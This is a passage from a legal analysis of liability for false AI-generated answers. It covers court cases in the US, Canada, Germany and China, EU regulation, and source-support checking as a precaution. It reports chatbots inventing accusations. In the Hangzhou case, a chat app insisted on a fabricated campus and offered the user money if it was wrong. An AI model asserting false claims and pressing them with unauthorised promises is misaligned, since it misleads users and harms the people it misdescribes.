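The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* uses a hypothetical company to explain why software can defame. The company's program searches court records and reports people's convictions. Someone looks up Jack Schmack, and the program reports that he was convicted of child molestation, based on somebody else's records and with invented quotations from the indictment. Volokh would hold the company liable if Schmack had complained and it had done nothing. If Schmack was a private person, Volokh would also allow a claim without any complaint, provided the company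 had carelessly used a method prone to such errors when a reasonably effective, safer one was available.

The background-check analogy fits AI search well, because both kinds of program misreport their source documents. It fits less well on the cost of checking, because a background-check company reports on one kind of subject from one kind of record and can test for a few known errors. Volokh accepts that a chatbot's wider scope could affect what counts as negligent. He also leaves aside the background-check statutes, although American law already requires companies that sell consumer reports to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy.

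### Doubts about liability for damaged reputations

Volokh was unsure whether courts should go this far, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* gives several reasons. Lay juries may not be able to tell good expert evidence from bad, and each case would be expensive to defend even when the company won. OpenAI could afford lawyers and insurance, but a new competitor might not be able to. Companies might respond by limiting what their programs output about real people, including true information.

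One could therefore limit liability for negligent design to physical injury and property damage, excluding harm to reputation. Volokh takes this argument seriously but does not adopt it. He points out that a reporter can reduce the risk of a negligence suit by taking extra care with one story, whereas an AI company may not be able to do that for each answer. Its software also cannot reliably tell a public figure, who has to prove more than negligence, from a private one.

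A source-support check weakens the point about individual care, because it examines the particular sentence and page. It doesn't remove the fear of blander answers, because a provider afraid of lawsuits would choose a strict threshold, and the strictest checker in the test by Liu and colleagues flagged 70% of the supported answers.

In a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, the torts scholar John Goldberg agreed with most of Volokh's analysis but thought companies faced less risk of liability. In his view, a person whose job application failed because the prospective employer's AI query returned a false accusation would have a strong claim. Someone who only hears from a friend that a certain question produces a false answer about them, and does not know who else has seen it, would struggle to prove causation or damage. A prominent disclaimer would make judges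 more sceptical still. Goldberg also expected legislators to protect the industry once a few plaintiffs had won. He thought it more reasonable to worry about too little liability than too much.

Goldberg seems right about proof, at least for most people. The bar maker could search for its own name and find the false sentence, but it would struggle to show which customers had read it.

### What happened in the cases

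*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, is the most important American ruling so far. When a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled from the foundation. The judge still ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds: no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had not shown damage (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

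The court's reasoning on fault matters most here. Under the ordinary negligence standard, the judge asked what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters "identified no evidence of what procedures" such a publisher would have used, according to the ruling quoted in Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* adds that he offered no testimony, documents or expert report on the point. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this.

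Walters's lawyer argued instead that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, the ABA Journal reports. That is surely correct, since otherwise every newspaper would be negligent. But a plaintiff could still argue negligence by naming a specific missing precaution and proving what it costs and how often it works.

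A plaintiff could naturally name a source-support check as the precaution the provider should have taken. In Walters's case, ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't open the document the journalist had linked to, so it had no source for the accusation, and such a check would have failed the answer. The provider's defense that it leads the industry would also be weaker against this plaintiff, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a court can find that a whole industry has been too slow to adopt a precaution. The Georgia judge had no evidence that the AI industry had been.

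The Canadian case of *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) comes closer to requiring a check. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site that said the airline did not give the discount after travel. To find this contradiction, a competent checker would have had to compare only two short texts.

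Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have followed the link. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal didn't say what care would have been enough. It handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The duty came from the relationship between an airline and its customer, and a search engine has no such relationship with a company it describes.

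The American case most like the bar maker's is still undecided. In late 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said they had seen on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. There had been no such lawsuit. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, alleging that none of the pages cited in the AI Overview contained the accusation.

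One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the statements were false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case much stronger than earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. So far, the two sides have argued about where to hold the trial. Wolf River had put its losses at $24.7 million in a letter that came with the lawsuit, so Google had 30 days to move the case to federal court. Google took almost three months, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota state court. The case was still in pre-trial in February, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), and there seems to have been no ruling on negligence since.

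If the complaint is accurate, Wolf River can offer the proof that Walters lacked. It could run several commercial checkers on the AI Overview and the cited pages, then show the jury which would have flagged the accusation and how much each would have charged.

### Public figures and the importance of a complaint

Public officials and public figures in the United States can't win a defamation case by proving negligence alone. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A provider that merely left out a sensible check would not have done either, so these plaintiffs rely on having complained to the provider about the statement.

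James Keene is suing Google in Illinois. He alleges that an AI Overview said he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say this. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in September. In an amended complaint filed in October, Keene says that he complained repeatedly from May 2025 and that false statements continued until late September 2026. Google has argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking an overview as fact, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026).

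A Delaware judge took a similar view of complaints in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Adams (2026) refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's claim that Google's chatbots had invented accusations of rape and other crimes. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements at issue appeared. Adams reasoned that if the letters reached the people responsible and those people did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice. She distinguished *Walters*, which the Georgia court decided after both sides had gathered evidence. Her ruling only allows Starbuck's claim to go forward. She didn't decide whether an AI answer can be defamatory, because Google had accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that it can.

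In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh proposes that a company could respond to such complaints by listing the assertions it knows to be false and using a filter to compare each new answer with the list. The filter would miss some rewordings and block some harmless sentences, but the company would have to take only reasonable steps. Where a credible source makes an accusation and the person accused disputes it, Volokh is inclined not to require the company to investigate. This limit matches what a support checker can do, because the checker tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

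### Books, free speech and Section 230

The best precedent for providers is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, ate them, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether its books were accurate. The court feared that such a duty would discourage people from publishing ideas. It also refused to treat the information in a book as a product for strict liability.

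This makes it harder for a person injured by a false health answer to win. However, Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book and only bought finished copies from a British publisher, whereas an AI provider's own software composes the answer. The court also distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. A plaintiff would argue that an AI answer is more like a chart than a book. That argument might work for a dosage calculator but seems weak for a paragraph about the history of a drug.

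The Dallas Bar Association (2026) notes that some scholars would treat AI companies as distributors, like bookshops. A bookshop has to act once it knows or has reason to know that a book is defamatory, but it needn't read its stock in advance. Under that rule, a provider would have to check answers about the bar maker only after the bar maker complained. Volokh regards this as the least that AI companies owe, because bookshops, unlike AI companies, don't create the material they distribute.

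The First Amendment limits all these claims but doesn't rule them out. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed private people to sue for defamation if they show negligence. The law is less settled for false statements that cause physical injury. Lawsuits over AI answers often rely more on product liability than on negligence, according to MTSU's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?*, and both theories raise free-speech problems when the complaint is about what the answer says. A court might worry less about a duty to check an answer against its cited page than about a duty to be right, because the provider could still report whatever the page says.

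Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act could block some claims before a court considers negligence. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Volokh argues that it doesn't cover errors that a company's own software introduces, and Goldberg finds this persuasive. Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled.

If Volokh is right, Section 230 would protect providers roughly when a source supports the assistant's answer. If the assistant invents the twelve illnesses, the false information comes from the provider, but if it accurately repeats a rival's planted page, the provider can argue that the information came from the rival. A support check catches invented claims and passes accurately repeated ones, so in the United States it may address exactly the harm for which providers are liable. A court could still decide that an answer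 in the provider's own words is the provider's information, even if it is faithful to the page.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, warn that such rules also affect how companies build their systems. They oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage investment in specific safety mechanisms. They compare, among others, systems that only quote sources and systems that retrieve pages and write new text. If Section 230 protected only quotations, companies would have a reason to quote more and summarise less. This would prevent many unsupported claims but make answers less useful to readers.

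The choice between negligence and actual malice also affects a provider's incentive to check. If a provider is liable only when it knew an answer was false, checking can hurt it, because each flag may become evidence of that knowledge. It could then prefer not to check. Negligence reverses this incentive, because not checking is itself the fault. A single flag is poor evidence that anyone knew an answer was false, though, if only about a quarter of a checker's flags are correct, as for gpt-6-sol when one answer in ten is unsupported.

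### Financial losses and errors the checker would have missed

A reader who loses money by following a wrong answer would have difficulty recovering it, because American courts are reluctant to compensate purely economic loss, partly because one mistake can affect an unlimited number of people. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 case about an auditor, Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "to an indeterminate class". Courts make an exception for negligent misrepresentation, but mostly for a limited group whom the speaker meant to guide. Moffatt was asking his own airline about its fares, whereas someone who asks a search engine about a tax allowance is one of billions of users and probably falls outside the exception.

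A plaintiff must also prove that the missing check would, more likely than not, have made a difference. Hobbs and Hinson tested two decision models on claims from AI search engines, and the models caught 55% and 58% of the unsupported ones. A plaintiff who relied on those averages would only just succeed. If a checker caught just under half of unsupported claims, every plaintiff who relied on its average would fail, even though the check would have protected nearly half of them.

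However, averages are a poor way to decide the question, because the plaintiff can repeat the check. If the provider kept the answer and the pages it fetched, an expert can run the checker on them and report the result. That result seems predictable for Keene's life sentence. It would be harder to predict in a case such as *Battle v. Microsoft*. Bing's AI described an aerospace educator named Jeffery Battle and then, after the word "however", gave the prison sentence of a terrorist named Jeffrey Battle. A checker that checked each claim separately might have found support for both. The court sent that dispute to arbitration in 2024, so it may never produce a ruling.

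The reader with the nut allergy would probably lose on causation as well, because a claim-by-claim check would not have detected the missing warning. This reader's lawyer should instead argue that the provider should have taken a different precaution, such as searching the source page for safety warnings.

Even if a check would have correctly flagged the accusation, this helps the plaintiff only if the provider would have acted on the flag. A court would presumably assume that a reasonable provider would withhold or correct an accusation that failed its check. That assumption is weaker if the checker raises many false alarms, because the provider could plausibly say that it would have published most flagged answers after a second look.

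### The role that the common law leaves for a check

In a negligence case, a source check would be most useful as evidence of care. A provider could show the jury what its checker catches on answers like the one that caused the harm, where it set the threshold, and what happened to answers that failed. If the provider had no check, the plaintiff could cite that as evidence of negligence, using the Hand test to argue that the provider should have had one. *Walters* shows how effective such evidence can be when the other side has none.

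Courts could make the check a legal minimum, but only slowly. If no statute required the check, each plaintiff would have to prove again that it was a reasonable precaution, until the result became so predictable that lawyers treated it as a rule. Checks on accusations that someone has already reported as false are the most likely to reach that point. For ordinary answers, error rates vary too much between subjects, and change too quickly, for one court's finding to settle the next case.

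The common law is least likely to provide a complete defence. A provider that ran a good check but ignored the bar maker's letter could still be negligent. Canadian defamation law comes a little closer to providing one. Since *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), Canadian publishers have had a defence if they wrote on a matter of public interest and tried diligently to verify the allegation. A source check might help to show diligence, but it compares a sentence with a web page without verifying that the page is true. A lawsuit by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom an AI Overview allegedly described as a sex offender, might have tested whether the defence extends to AI answers. He ended it in July 2026, as Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

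## What courts in Germany and China have said about checking answers

In May 2026 a German court found that Google can compare an AI Overview with the web pages it draws on. Five months earlier, a Chinese court had found that a provider cannot review the accuracy of everything its model writes. Neither court made checking a legal duty. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the German court considered whether known pages support an answer, while the Chinese court considered whether answers on any subject are accurate.

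### Two publishers and another company's scam

The German case involved a Munich publishing house with an online shop, Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The regional court's judgment, LG München I (2026), reprints the AI Overviews. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). On 20 January 2026 this search produced an overview that began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It connected the publishers with two other firms, described subscription traps and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. On 26 January the same search produced an overview about bills for "Premium Gold packages" after telephone calls that many people could not remember.

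Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning about a different company. The article contained no reference to either publisher.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers demanded by letter and email that Google stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February the search returned an overview with similar main points. Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later overviews told readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

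The court granted a preliminary injunction on 28 May, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It banned eight statements about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary, and refused to ban two others.

### Why the overview counted as Google's own statement

In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that the operator of a search engine that only lists links need not act until someone tells it of a violation that is obvious at first glance. It reasoned that people could not navigate the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to vet pages would be practically impossible to fulfil. The operator also usually cannot investigate the facts, because it has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. Google argued that the same protection covers AI Overviews because they only display other people's information.

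LG München I disagreed. It reasoned in paragraph 34 that an overview presents the search results in its own words and under its own headings, from the opening "Yes" to the closing advice, and that only Google can influence the algorithms behind it. In paragraph 35, the court considered it most important that the overviews contained statements found in none of the linked pages, none of which connected the publishers with the other firms.

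The court also thought that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply, because links already make the internet usable and nobody needs an overview in the same way. If the protection did apply, victims would have no remedy, because they could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false statements, and Google would have to act only if the violation was obvious. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists this lack of a remedy as one of the judgment's three main grounds, along with the overview's own wording and its unsupported claims.

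The court also distinguished a 2013 ruling on autocomplete, the feature that suggests search terms. Under that ruling, Google is responsible for its suggestions in principle but must act only once it learns of a possible violation. An overview goes further than autocomplete because it formulates an answer rather than just helping to formulate a question.

Google also argued that sensible users see the links, know that AI makes mistakes and can check for themselves. The court accepted in paragraph 43 that this might be true but held that it did not remove liability. German courts take the same approach to magazine covers. Many people read only the cover, so a publisher is liable for a false statement on it if readers can understand the statement without opening the magazine. The overviews read as complete answers and contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that overviews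 would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to open every link.

The court gave Google's freedom of expression little weight against the publishers' reputation. It found that an overview is the output of an algorithm and mainly a business activity, not an expression of anyone's convictions. It also held that Google could not rely on the exemptions for hosts and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act.

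### Comparing the overview with its pages

In paragraph 39, the court found that Google cannot readily verify what a stranger has written on a web page, but can check its own new statements, at least by comparing them with the pages they are based on. This comparison is a source-support check, though the court did not call it that. Google could do it through suitable control mechanisms, so the court was not asking for a person to read every overview.

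In paragraph 45 the court considered when such a duty might begin. One option was to require a check of a statement only after someone points out that it may be unlawful. The publishers had given such notice twice, by email and through Google's own form. But the court did not think it appropriate to limit the duty to obvious violations, because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the website owners. Google had not made that comparison even after the complaints.

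That limit was important here because Google argued that it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other firms, and so the complaint had not revealed an obvious violation. This is a fair answer from a search engine that merely links to someone else's accusation. But to check an overview, Google only needed to find out whether any of the cited pages made the connection.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this part of the judgment could matter more to search engines than the ruling that an overview is Google's own statement. If other courts follow it, providers will need staff or software to compare a challenged answer with its sources. But the court only considered the idea. It held Google directly liable for its own statement, and that liability does not depend on a complaint.

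Google also said at the hearing that such liability would make it impossible to use AI in search. The court noted that Google had neither explained this nor produced evidence for it. The court did not discuss how often checkers err or what they cost, so the judgment is weak authority on whether checking every overview would be reasonable.

### Why a check would not have been a defence

An injunction under section 1004 of the German Civil Code requires no fault, so the publishers would have been entitled to the same order even if Google had run the best checker available and the false statements had still got through. A check could have helped only by stopping the overviews from appearing.

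Correcting the text afterwards was not enough either. By the time of the judgment, the search showed different overviews. But Google had not signed a promise to refrain from the statements or pay a penalty, and LG München I found that the algorithms might produce them again.

The court did mention the missing check when it considered whether the statements were true. In Germany, someone who makes a factual statement that damages a reputation generally has to prove it. Google pointed to bad reviews by unknown customers, but the court found these insufficient and remarked that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the statements in any way (paragraph 80). German press law sometimes allows a publisher to report a damaging allegation that nobody can prove or disprove, if the publisher has researched it carefully. A real investigation might therefore have helped Google with some of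 the statements, but comparing an overview with anonymous reviews would hardly count as one.

Fault would matter if the publishers sued for lost sales under section 823. Section 824 covers false statements of fact that endanger someone's credit or livelihood, even if the speaker did not know the statement was false but should have. In such a case Google could use a check as evidence of care, as it could before an American jury. The publishers would answer that Google could have made a comparison but failed to do so even after they complained.

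Their claim would be strongest for sales lost after 2 February. The Munich court did not need to decide whether a careful provider checks answers against their sources before anyone complains, but a court considering the January overviews would have to.

Fault also matters when a provider breaches an injunction, because German courts fine only intentional or careless breaches. A provider under an injunction therefore has good reason to check every new answer about the company concerned and to keep the results.

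### Whether a checker would have caught the errors

Nobody seems to have run a checker on the two overviews, but the judgment describes the pages in enough detail to predict some of the results a checker would give.

| Statement about the publishers | Evidence described in the judgment | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| They are connected with two other firms | No linked page made the connection | Unsupported |
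| The shop sends bills after supposed telephone calls | Apparently an article about another company | Unsupported, if the claim names the shop |
| They trap customers in subscriptions | Reviews about poor service, not unwitting subscriptions | Unsupported, if the claim names them |
| They change names and web addresses to hide their identity | According to Google, forum posts about such changes | Probably unsupported |
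| They don't unlock paid content and can't be reached | Possibly individual customer reviews | Could pass |
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | The article about another company, and customer complaints | Uncertain |

The false claim of a connection with the other firms should be the easiest to catch, and the court relied on it most. The court treated the first sentence, about dubious practices, as an opinion. Opinions have strong protection in Germany, but this one rested mainly on the false connection, so the court banned it too. The connection could still go unchecked if the splitter drops bracketed text, because both overviews put it in brackets.

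The claim about telephone bills is harder to check because the overview's sentence about unexpected invoices after a supposed call did not name the sender. Unless the splitter adds the shop's name, the checker will test a general claim about invoices against an article that apparently describes such invoices, and it would then pass the claim.

The customer reviews show that a source can support a statement without establishing that it is true. A checker might reasonably pass a complaint about locked content if a reviewer had made it. The court still banned the statement, because reviews by unknown users didn't prove it and Google had made the complaints its own by turning them into general statements about the company. A strict checker might catch the change from "one customer says" to "paid content is not unlocked", but a lenient one would probably accept it.

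A provider that withheld any overview containing a claim that failed the check would need to catch only one error to stop that overview. The first overview contained at least four statements that its sources apparently did not establish. A checker that misses four in ten unsupported claims would miss all four only about 3% of the time if its errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because most of the statements involve the same confusion of names. Still, a competent checker would have had a good chance of stopping both overviews.

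A checker might also have flagged a statement that Google was free to publish. The publishers asked the court to ban the statement that they worked with a certain debt collector. The court refused because the claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. If no page mentioned the debt collector, a checker would have been right to call the claim unsupported.

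The court also refused to ban the statement that the publishers sold subscriptions dishonestly. It found that the overviews did not contain this statement, although readers might infer it. This was a generous reading, because the first overview ended with a warning about "a known scheme" that sells subscriptions in a dubious way. Under German law, an implied claim is unlawful only if it is a claim of fact and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. The answer about the oat bar recall and the sick wedding guests might therefore pass a claim-by-claim check and also avoid an injunction.

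### An invented campus in Hangzhou

In June 2025 a man in China asked a chat app about admissions at a college, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The court has not published the judgment, so lawyers rely on its summary. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons, the court reasoned that the app's promise did not bind the company because an AI has no legal personality and the company had not used the app to make such promises.

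The court held that the company would be liable only if it was at fault. It classed the app as a service rather than a product, partly because the app's answers have no stable, inspectable standard of quality. It also reasoned that product liability without fault would burden providers too heavily and hold back innovation. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports two further reasons: generating text is not generally a high-risk activity, and developers have limited control over what their models write.

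According to CTILS, the court then considered three kinds of duty to decide whether the company had taken enough care. Providers must strictly review illegal and harmful content. They must also clearly warn users that answers may be wrong, which this company had done on its welcome page, in its user agreement and beside the answers.

The third duty concerns accuracy. Article 4(5) of China's interim rules on generative AI requires providers to take effective measures to "improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content". The court read this as a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee correct answers. A general chat app receives an enormous number of unpredictable questions on every subject, so reviewing all its answers for accuracy is not yet technically feasible. The provider must adopt industry-standard technical measures and match the market's average reliability. Services for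 health, counselling or emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

This company met the ordinary standard. Its model had passed the required security assessments, and it showed that it used several layers of safeguards. The user would probably have lost anyway, since he could not show that the false information had affected any of his decisions.

The drawback of a test based on the market average is that no provider has to run a source check until its competitors do. An American court, by contrast, can find that a whole trade has been too slow to adopt a safeguard. The Hangzhou court did, however, describe the duty of care as adjustable, so it could rise as the technology improves. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, lists retrieval-augmented generation (fetching documents before answering) among the safeguards that have helped Chinese providers defend against claims. If fetching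 sources becomes part of ordinary care, a natural next step would be to require providers to check answers against them, though no Chinese court seems to have done so.

### How far the two courts disagree

Both courts may be right about feasibility. A program can compare an overview with its cited pages using only texts that the provider already has, but to establish whether a college has a particular campus, someone first has to find a reliable page about it. None of the published accounts mentions that the app searched the web. If it did not, there was no source to compare with its answer.

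The app replied that its answer was wrong after the user gave it admissions information from the college's website. Fetching that page before answering would therefore have been a useful precaution, because a support check could then have detected that the page did not mention the campus.

The Hangzhou finding should not excuse a provider that cites sources from checking whether those sources support its answers, since the cheapest checks are affordable even at Google's scale. The Munich finding that an answer can be compared with its sources doesn't establish that automated comparison is reliable. Reliability matters less after a complaint, because a person can then read the disputed answer and a few source pages.

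The courts differed over warnings. The Hangzhou court counted the company's notices towards its defence, whereas the Munich court did not accept the caution of sensible users as an excuse. This is partly because the complainant in Hangzhou was a user who was shown the warnings, while the complainants in Munich were publishers. A notice to readers does little to help a company whose customers go elsewhere as a precaution.

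The Munich and Hangzhou courts also differ on whether a claimant must prove fault, and this could decide a case. Under the Hangzhou approach, the publishers would have had to prove that Google was careless, and their best evidence would have been the overview of 10 February. The Hangzhou claimant, who was told about an invented campus, would probably have lost in Munich too, because the injunction there protected the publishers' reputation and the app had written nothing damaging about him.

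### Berlin, the other German rulings and the appeals

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of what an AI Overview is. A perfume distributor wanted to stop Google's AI answers from using its brand names when listing cheaper imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) refused to order this. It found that a reasonably attentive user understands an overview as a summary of search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. It also found that Google does not determine what the answer contains, because that depends on what other people have published, whereas the Munich court had emphasised Google's control over the algorithms.

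The legal questions were different, however, because the distributor relied on trade mark and competition law. The Berlin court had to decide whether Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The distributor expressly said it was not complaining that Google had failed to act after a notice, so the court did not decide whether a provider has to check an answer once someone has complained about it.

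SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's commentary, argues that the two decisions need not contradict each other, because the Berlin answers largely stayed within what the linked pages contained, while the Munich overviews went beyond them. On this reading, a claim is more likely to count as the provider's own if its sources don't support it, and a support check would help the provider avoid such claims.

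The Munich judgment is stricter on providers than that rule would be. The court treated the overview's own wording and structure as reasons for liability, and it banned statements that may well have come from real reviews. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because a provider that is responsible for every answer has an incentive to block too much.

Three other German courts have leaned towards liability, according to Vetrugno. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted on competition grounds that Google could in principle be liable for an AI Overview, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to something a chatbot had made up. In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law. The Berlin ruling is hard to reconcile with Vetrugno's view that the German courts are converging.

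Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google announced in June that it would appeal against the Munich judgment. Google considers the decision wrong and maintains that most overviews are accurate, but it accepts that some miss context or misread web pages, according to the Russian news site Ferra.ru (2026), citing Reuters. The court seems not to have ruled on the appeal by early December. These injunction proceedings will end at the higher regional court in Munich, because German law does not allow appeals to the Federal Court of Justice over preliminary injunctions.

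The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, but no decision seems to have followed yet. In November, *KI-Chatbots* (2026), a news item for insurance brokers, still cited the Hamm ruling as the authority for holding companies responsible for what their chatbots tell customers.

Schebitz (2026) reports in *BGH verhandelt Haftung von Facebook für Falschzitate* that the Federal Court of Justice was also due to hear a case on 27 October about a false quotation on Facebook. The case concerns a social network, not an AI answer, but it covers both an injunction and damages, so the judgment could show what the court expects a platform to have done before it owes compensation.

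## How a regulator could write the check into a rule

No European Union or US federal law seems to require providers to check AI answers against their sources. The closest text is a suggestion in voluntary US guidance. A regulator could borrow wording for such a rule from several existing laws and learn from US credit-reporting law, which has dealt with a similar problem for more than fifty years.

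### What existing rules require

The EU's AI Act sets an accuracy standard only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. The listed high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary search answers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

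Search assistants do fall under the Act's transparency duties. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI and mark generated text so that software can recognise it. Providers of systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the duty to tell people was not postponed. Neither duty helps a reader find out whether the recall notice supports the sentence about twelve illnesses.

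A regulator could copy wording from the 2026 regulation. It bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. Under a recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of such images. A similar clause could cover unsupported accusations, but it would also need to limit false alarms, because wrongly blocking a health warning does more harm than wrongly blocking a picture.

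The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies more directly. Providers of search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks" every year, take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, and publish the results (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). Google Search has had these duties since 2023, and ChatGPT's begin in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is unclear how far the duties will cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

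The systemic risks include illegal content and harm to public health, elections and fundamental rights. Widespread errors in health answers could qualify, but one false sentence about the bar maker probably would not. The Act doesn't specify how to measure a risk. Google explains in its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) that it devised its own method "absent regulatory guidance". It wrote 42 risk statements, estimated how severe and likely each harm would be without safeguards and what risk remained with them, and concluded that its measures were well tailored. A provider could do all this conscientiously without counting unsupported claims.

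Google also filed a separate risk assessment of AI Overviews before launching them in the EU, according to *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA* (Ferrari, 2025). In April 2026, Italy's communications regulator asked the European Commission to evaluate AI Overviews and AI Mode, partly because of the risk of misinformation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications Regulatory Authority filed request to European Commission*. The Commission does not appear to have announced any finding.

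The EU could ask for source checks without passing a new law. The European Board for Digital Services has not yet named any safeguard a "best practice", but it plans to do so in future reports. The DSA also allows the Commission to issue guidelines on particular risks, and these could recommend that search engines publish the share of claims in their AI answers that lack support. Outside researchers could then test these figures, because the DSA gives them access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to study whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

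The DSA's rules on complaints fit AI answers less well. They require hosting services to consider notices about illegal content, and their drafters had user uploads in mind. Wrong advice about allergies is usually not illegal, so a notice about it would usually fall outside these rules. The DSA also forbids governments to impose a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store. Whether this rules out a compulsory source check depends on whose statement an AI answer is, and the Munich and Berlin courts disagree about that.

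### New product liability rules from 9 December

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers software, even when supplied free of charge, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Assistants already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, at least until a change is large enough to make them a new product. Lawyers could dispute when that happens for a service that changes every few weeks.

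Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, and companies such as the bar maker can't claim under it.

The reader with the nut allergy might have a claim, but only if the answer counts as part of a product, because recital 13 excludes mere information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held, under the old directive, that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. An AI provider would rely on this ruling. The allergic reader would reply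 that the defect is in the software that produced the answer, and no court seems to have decided this question.

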